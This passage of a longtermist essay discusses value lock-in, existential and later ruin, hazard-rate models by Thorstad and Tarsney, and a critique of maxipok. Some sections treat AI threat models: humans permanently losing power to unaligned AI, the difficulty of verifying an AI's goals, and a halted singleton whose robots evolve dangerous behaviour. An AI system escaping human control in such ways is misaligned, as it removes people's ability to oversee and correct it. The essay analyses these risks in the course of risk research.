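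Forethought describes other ways of gaining this kind of control. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might also design its citizens to approve of it, so that it would hardly need to watch them. People could alter their own minds too, for instance to make a religious belief immune to evidence. There would also be fewer disruptions. At technological maturity no new invention could upset the existing order, and superintelligent advisers would help rulers avoid mistakes. A single world power would face no foreign rivals.

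A regime would not need all of these tools at the start. Forethought's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is that a government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Suppose every period carries a 1% chance of losing power. Because the periods double in length, the government would need only 37 of them to last a trillion years, and would have about a 69% chance of doing so. If the risk were 1% per decade instead, it would have only about an even chance of lasting 700 years. The outcome therefore depends on whether the government can use each period to secure a longer one.

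The decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A tyranny that reached escape velocity before technological maturity would bring about a flawed realization, while a faction that did so in a mature and flourishing civilization would bring about subsequent ruination. Forethought thinks escape velocity may already be possible, but expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by only about a third by 2100, so how good the future will be would still be mostly undecided.

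### Can anyone verify an AI's goals?

Lock-in of this kind protects good values only if the founders know what their AI's goals are. They can restart the original version to check whether later versions have departed from it, but this doesn't show whether the original was wrong. If the founders misunderstood the original's goals, error correction and redundant copies would still preserve those goals.

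Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that alignment is unsolved. They suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort, because developers can test an AI in large numbers of simulated emergencies and may learn to read its thoughts directly. They expect that humans could permanently lose power to AI if they keep building more capable systems without solving alignment.

One reason to doubt the value of testing comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their core argument as saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is particularly troubling for an institution meant to last millions of years, since it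 would surely meet situations nobody had tested. The argument also applies to evolved minds, so keeping biological humans in charge would not entirely avoid the problem.

Verification is harder still when the parties distrust each other. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers tried to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Entrants wrote software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that would confirm whether an object was a real warhead, and the winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, though not every misunderstanding about what a program does. Experts could read this ordinary code line by line, but Assadi warns that advanced AI systems might understand their own workings no better than we understand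 our brains, if they resemble today's neural networks.

Forethought is more hopeful that future methods will let people understand an AGI's internal workings well enough to check its goals. That may be right, but an institution that locks in its values before these methods exist would be relying on an AI that nobody had properly checked.

### Securing values or keeping them open to correction

Whether stability is desirable depends on what it preserves. There are four combinations:

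| | Stable institutions | Unstable institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Good setup** | Likely to last unless something outside destroys it | Exposed to later ruin |
| **Bad setup** | Beyond repair, so a flawed realization | Open to repair |

Here "good" has its everyday meaning and not Bostrom's looser one.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why a bad setup might be especially stable under a world government. A global totalitarian state would have no freer neighbor to show its elites that a better life was possible. With no rivals to fall behind, it could also avoid all change, which is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

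A simple model shows when stability is better than instability. Suppose a lasting good future is worth 1 and a lasting bad one is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the initial setup is good. If institutions are unstable, let *r* be the chance that they permanently lose a good setup and *s* the chance that they permanently repair a bad one. Perfectly stable institutions are then worth *p*, and unstable ones are worth *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*s*. Stability is better if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, meaning that the chance of having a good setup and losing it is greater than the chance of having a bad one and repairing it. If *r* is 40% and *s* is 50%, the founders should prefer stability only if they are more than about 56% sure that their setup is good.

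Founders are likely to overestimate *p*. Forethought observes that failing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless, because fascists might take over later. A fascist could use the same reasoning to lock out liberal democracy. Forethought also worries that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views and on leaders having to answer their critics. A civilization might lose both if it designed its descendants to agree with it and its ruler never heard an opposing argument.

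An AI version of James Madison could have protected the liberties in the US Constitution, but it might equally have preserved the compromises over slavery. An institution that judges everything by its founders' views can fail to distinguish moral progress from moral decay, because both can depart from those views.

One compromise is to lock in a procedure instead of a set of conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an institution that only makes sure future decisions are democratic, and another that only enforces a ban on certain weapons. Bostrom likewise argues that a singleton could be minimal and allow experiments, since it could step in later if an experiment became dangerous. This seems much better than freezing every value, but someone must still decide which changes the procedure should permit. For example, if voters can design future voters, a democracy might keep its elections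 but lose any real chance of correcting itself.

The conflict would be less serious if careful reflection tended to lead everyone to similar values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is possible. If it does, institutions that kept studying philosophy might end up with similar values whatever they valued at the start, but an institution that had banned such study could not benefit.

### How competition could erode values

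Leaving everything open is also dangerous, because competition may change a civilization in ways that none of the competitors would choose. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

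Bostrom suggests that uploads, minds copied from human brains into computers, might hire specialized modules to do arithmetic, handle language and eventually make their personal decisions. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would be less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious to benefit from it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but have no time for love, art, play or anything else except work. An upload population might double in days, so these changes could happen much faster than biological evolution.

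Minds that still valued these things might even survive in the same numbers as before while their share of the world's resources shrank towards zero. Although the survivors' lives might be as pleasant as ever, Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported far more good lives.

The economist Robin Hanson modeled a related process in space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumes that colonists differ in their values, act independently and can claim any empty star system they reach first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches *N* seeds, of which one in *A* survives to found another colony. If *N*/*A* were greater than 1 at the frontier, the number of colonies there would grow, and some colonists could trade some of this growth for speed, pull ahead and become the new frontier. At a stable frontier, *N*/*A*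 is therefore exactly 1, and the colonists move at the highest average speed they can sustain. Those who spend resources on other things fall behind.

Hanson's result describes the frontier, a small part of the settled universe. In his model, the frontier leaves large amounts of unused resources behind it, though he expects any stragglers to hurry to catch up. His result also depends on many generations of colonists making fairly short journeys. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and so might give selection less opportunity to change colonists' values.

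Selection could eventually change what our descendants want as well as what they do. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that enough further evolution will probably lead them to directly value having more descendants. He says he has long been used to the idea that they will be weird. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on how much else they still valued.

Technological maturity could make this erosion worse. Assadi points out that rapid technological change has protected us from selection, because practices that win at one level of technology have little time to spread before the next arrives. Once technology stops changing, the most competitive practices could spread everywhere and stay dominant. Forethought, however, expects institutions to become more stable once new inventions stop disrupting them. Both effects seem plausible, and which matters more probably depends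 on whether anyone coordinates the competitors. Hanson (2008) likewise argues that our descendants' behavior in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition decides what happens: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defense. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. That chance is about 1.6% for someone who is 75% confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones have failed, and 12.5% for someone who is 50% confident of each. These figures don't account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. They are also not estimates of ruin, because an evolutionary future might turn out to be good.

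Patient competitors might also keep their values without coordinating. Carl Shulman made the earliest argument of this kind that Assadi knows of, which is that a group could compete as hard as everyone else for a while, then live as it wished once it was safe from rivals. This works only if rivals eventually can't threaten the group and its values survive until then.

Bostrom thinks that if competition leads to a terrible outcome by default, only a singleton can prevent it. A singleton might, for example, tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize minds that still enjoy their lives. A single country that tried this would fall behind less scrupulous rivals. The catastrophe is ephemeral realization if humanity reaches maturity without any way to prevent the erosion, and subsequent ruination if a mature civilization had a secure way to prevent it and later lost it. An AI singleton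 that halted could be an example of subsequent ruination. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that its defenses against other AIs would stop working, while its robots might keep running unsupervised and evolve dangerous behavior.

Bostrom and Assadi both acknowledge that a singleton strong enough to control evolution could also become a permanent tyranny. Assadi suggests that coordination among several powers may be more promising. AI could help by enforcing treaties that no government could later break. But as Forethought notes, each side would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which the disarmament contest suggests could be difficult.

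## Does the risk of later ruin matter for decisions made now?

Bostrom wrote that in practice "we need not worry about subsequent ruination", because all we can do now about events after technological maturity is to reach maturity with the best possible prospects. That claim is too strong, because two civilizations could both reach maturity in good order and still differ a lot in how likely they are to come to ruin. He also pointed out that we need the probability of later ruin to work out how much we gain by reducing the other existential risks. The answer changes dramatically if later ruin is almost certain.

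### What later ruin does to the value of survival

Suppose a lasting good future is worth 1 and a future with a catastrophe at any stage is worth 0. Let *m* be the chance that humanity reaches maturity with a good setup, and *s* the chance of ruin after that. The expected value of the future is then *m*(1 − *s*), so raising *m* by one percentage point gains (1 − *s*)% of the value of a lasting good future. The gain is 0.99% if *s* is 1%, 0.5% if *s* is 50%, and 0.1% if *s* is 90%.

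These figures are surprisingly close together, given how little anyone knows about *s*. Raising the estimate of *s* from 1% to 50% only roughly halves the value of preventing an earlier catastrophe. Reducing that value a thousandfold would require confidence that *s* is 99.9%. Someone who thought 1% and 99.9% equally likely should use the average, about 50%.

The risk of later ruin also makes no difference to some choices. If one project reduces the risk of a pandemic and another the risk of nuclear war, the value of each is multiplied by (1 − *s*), so their ranking stays the same. The risk of later ruin does matter when we compare either project with something whose value doesn't depend on the far future, such as relieving poverty today, or with an attempt to lower *s* itself.

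The gain also depends on when ruin comes. If *s* is 90% but ruin typically comes after humanity has realized half its potential, the gain from one percentage point is 0.55% rather than 0.1%.

### Why a constant risk makes survival worth so little

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), uses a hazard rate instead of a single probability of ruin. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The value of reducing this century's risk follows in four steps:

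1. Humanity can expect *v*(1 − *r*) from this century, *v*(1 − *r*)² from the next, and so on. The total is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only 4*v* if the risk is 20%.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for the century and can expect the same total again afterwards. Survival is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*.
3. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*.
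4. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also makes survival less valuable. If *v* is the value of one extra century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1*v*, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. Removing the century's risk completely would gain only *v*, far less than the astronomical values that Bostrom and others attach to preventing existential catastrophe.

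Thorstad tries several ways to increase the gain. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century at once, starting from 20%, is still worth only five-ninths of *v*. If the value of each century grows as the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v*, and if it grows as the cube, about 60*v*.

A sudden jump in value would matter much more. If humanity matured next century and every later century were a million times as valuable as this one, the cut from 20% to 18% would be worth about 80,000*v*, even if the risk in every later century stayed at 20%. Thorstad warns against relying on rapid growth, since it would have to start soon to help much.

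### The time of perils

The other way to get an astronomical value is for the risk to fall. Suppose it is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century. Survivors could then expect to last about a million centuries, so raising the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points would be worth about 20,000*v*. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through a short dangerous period.

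If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *q*, the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it never exceeds *fv*. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. For a cut from 20% to 18% this century, the formula gives:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
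|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| One in a million | 20,000*v* | 16,000*v* | 2,700*v* | 290*v* | 0.5*v* |

For a safer first century to help much, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low. With 50 dangerous centuries, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of getting through, so making the first one slightly safer hardly helps.

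If the dangerous period ends at technological maturity, *q* is the hazard rate for subsequent ruination. The value of preventing a catastrophe this century then depends mainly on this risk, which nobody will face until much later.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or how much it would help. He considers greater international unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. Its government might then value safety 20 times as much, but the hypothesis depends on a much larger change.

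Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument using a model of economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about existential risk usually blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth might be able to steer one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

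Thorstad does not expect settling space to help soon enough either. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so protection from asteroids and volcanoes would remove very little of the danger. A colony on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence, and settlements won't be far enough apart to give much protection for many millennia. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said that the time of perils hypothesis was among the most speculative ideas in this area and lacked the kind of evidence he wanted.

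These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary progress will soon reduce the risk. They are weaker against Bostrom's reasons for optimism, which concern a civilization with superintelligent advisers and few dangerous technologies left to discover. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage existential risks. Such an authority may be the most plausible way for the risk to fall by a factor of thousands within a century or two, so his case against the hypothesis is incomplete.

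Several replies argue that the hypothesis does not have to be probable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his conclusion requires us to believe there is almost no chance of reducing existential risk to nearly zero. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 200*v*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Even a constant risk of 1% per century would make surviving that long practically impossible, so anyone who agrees with Beckstead must take seriously the possibility of a much lower risk.

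A comment on Thorstad's forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* gives a reason to expect this. Richer and smarter societies will probably spend more on not dying, and should keep spending until further safety costs more than it is worth. With a vast future at stake, that point could come at a very low level of risk. However, this argument has the same problem as Aschenbrenner's model, because the people who pay for safety receive only a small part of the benefit.

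### How long our influence lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a related model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health program in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is an effort to prevent existential catastrophe during the next thousand years.

The benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the thousand years. The event can be negative, such as a later catastrophe that destroys civilization anyway, which would be subsequent ruination if it came after a good start at technological maturity. It can also be positive, such as the arrival of another civilization that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If these events happen at a constant rate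 *r* per year, the chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

In the simpler version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life a year, 600,000 times the benefit of the health program. Tarsney makes the deliberately cautious assumption that $1 million raises the chance of surviving the thousand years by two in 100 trillion. Each later year of influence is therefore worth 0.000000012 health programs. The influence lasts 1/*r* years on average, so preventing catastrophe does more good than the health program only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or roughly one in a million per century.

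In the other version, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled volume grows as the cube of time, so long survival is worth much more, and the threshold rises to about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. The result is very sensitive to *r*. Preventing catastrophe does about three times as much good as the health program if *r* is one in 10,000 per year, and about 33,000 times as much if it is one in 100,000.

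As with Thorstad's model, giving a little weight to optimistic possibilities makes a large difference. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is no more than one in a million per year. Tarsney calculates that the $1 million is still worth at least 47 health programs.

He is uneasy about this result because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value. On some pessimistic but plausible views, the whole advantage of preventing catastrophe might depend on assumptions that have less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of all being true. Many people think it would be fanatical to let such small probabilities decide what we do. On more optimistic views, the relevant probabilities are far larger and the worry mostly disappears. Whether the case for preventing existential catastrophe relies on tiny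 probabilities therefore depends partly on how likely a civilization is to last after maturity.

### Can we change the chance of later ruin?

Bostrom treats avoiding extinction, stagnation and flawed realization as the same thing as reaching maturity with the best possible prospects. They are not quite the same, because a setup with a 20% chance of later ruin and one with a 1% chance would presumably both count as good, though the second has better prospects.

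Reducing the risk of later ruin could be worth a lot. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of reaching maturity in good order and then faces a 20% chance of ruin. If a good future counts as 1 and failure or ruin as 0, the expected value of its future is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Lowering the chance of later ruin to 1% would raise this to 0.792, and so would raising the chance of a good maturity to 99%. In general, cutting the chance of later ruin by one percentage point adds more value than cutting the chance of earlier failure by one point whenever later ruin is the more likely of the two.

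But a percentage point might be much harder to gain in one case than in the other. Our descendants at maturity will know far more than we do about the dangers they face and will be far better equipped to deal with them. Anything we do now to protect them will be wasted if they would have done it anyway. This is a good reason for leaving the threat of hostile aliens to future generations, as Bostrom recommended in 2002.

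This reason is weaker when our choices could take options away from later generations. If near-term choices can make ruin certain, as Bostrom warned in the same paper, they can presumably also raise the risk of subsequent ruination from, say, 5% to 30%, and later generations might be just as unable to undo that.

Tarsney's model gives some reason for caution about how often choices made now affect later ruin. He thinks the effects of reforming institutions or changing values may not last as long as those of preventing extinction, because people can more easily reverse such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. A choice made now is most likely to affect later ruin if it leads to arrangements that nobody can change, such as an AI that permanently enforces its founders' rules.

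### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Bostrom's practical rule, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Subsequent ruination is an existential catastrophe, so maxipok already favors the setup with a 1% chance of later ruin over the one with a 20% chance. His remark that we need not worry about later ruin is therefore best taken to mean that we cannot work on it separately from the setup.

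William MacAskill and Assadi criticize maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we take the action. The total gain is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

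They call the part before the plus sign *existential impact*, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is *trajectory impact*, which comes from making futures without a catastrophe better or worse.

In the main example, *Strong World Government*, small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. Uniting would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If an undamaged future is worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Maxipok favors uniting, even though it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

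This example leaves out later ruin, which could change the answer. Lowering *s* counts as existential impact in their scheme, since it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose that without a world government humanity would also face a 10% chance of ruin after maturity, so that its future is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Uniting would be the better choice if it reduced the chance of later ruin below about 6.2%. Maxipok would recommend it if that chance were below 10.9%, so the rule gives the wrong answer only when the chance is between these two figures. If a world government made later ruin much more likely, for example because all its settlements shared the same weaknesses, maxipok would rightly count against it.

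MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok depends on a premise they call *Dichotomy*, which says that almost every likely future is either close to worthless or extremely good, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. If that were true, changing the chance of catastrophe would be nearly the only way to improve the long-term future. They consider three arguments for it:

- Any reasonably good civilization might eventually develop into a nearly ideal one, as a planet's gravity captures whatever comes close enough. They answer that an immortal dictator, for example, might find out what is good and not care.
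- There might be an upper limit to value that most surviving civilizations would come close to. They answer that there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can get, so futures could still differ greatly.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it have much value. They are undecided about this.

Their general objection is that different groups may divide up space and some may use their share well while others use it badly, so the total value could be anywhere between nothing and the maximum. We also don't know which theory of value is correct, and averaging over several theories tends to place more futures between worthless and excellent.

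Subsequent ruination gives another reason to doubt Dichotomy, since a civilization that falls after realizing half of its potential has an intermediate value. But even if Dichotomy were true and every future ended up either worthless or excellent, good setups could still be unequal, because one might have a 99% chance of an excellent future and another an 80% chance.

There are good replies to the critics of maxipok. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, and a few cases where it fails do not show that another rule would work better. It could also be justified by a weaker premise than Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the things that could be permanently locked in, and that would make the future worse, would destroy more than 90% of its value. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and following maxipok would mean trying to avoid them. Dividing space among a vast number of groups might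 not support the critics' case either, because differences between the groups would average out, making the total value hard to influence. And rival governments may find it easier to agree on preventing extinction than on which values and institutions should last.

MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges" as well as on preventing existential catastrophe. They define grand challenges as events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and rules that require governments to renew major treaties. Some of these measures might lower the chance of later ruin by keeping mistakes reversible. A decision that reduced that chance from 10% to 9.9% would qualify as a grand challenge, though nobody could measure so small a change in advance.
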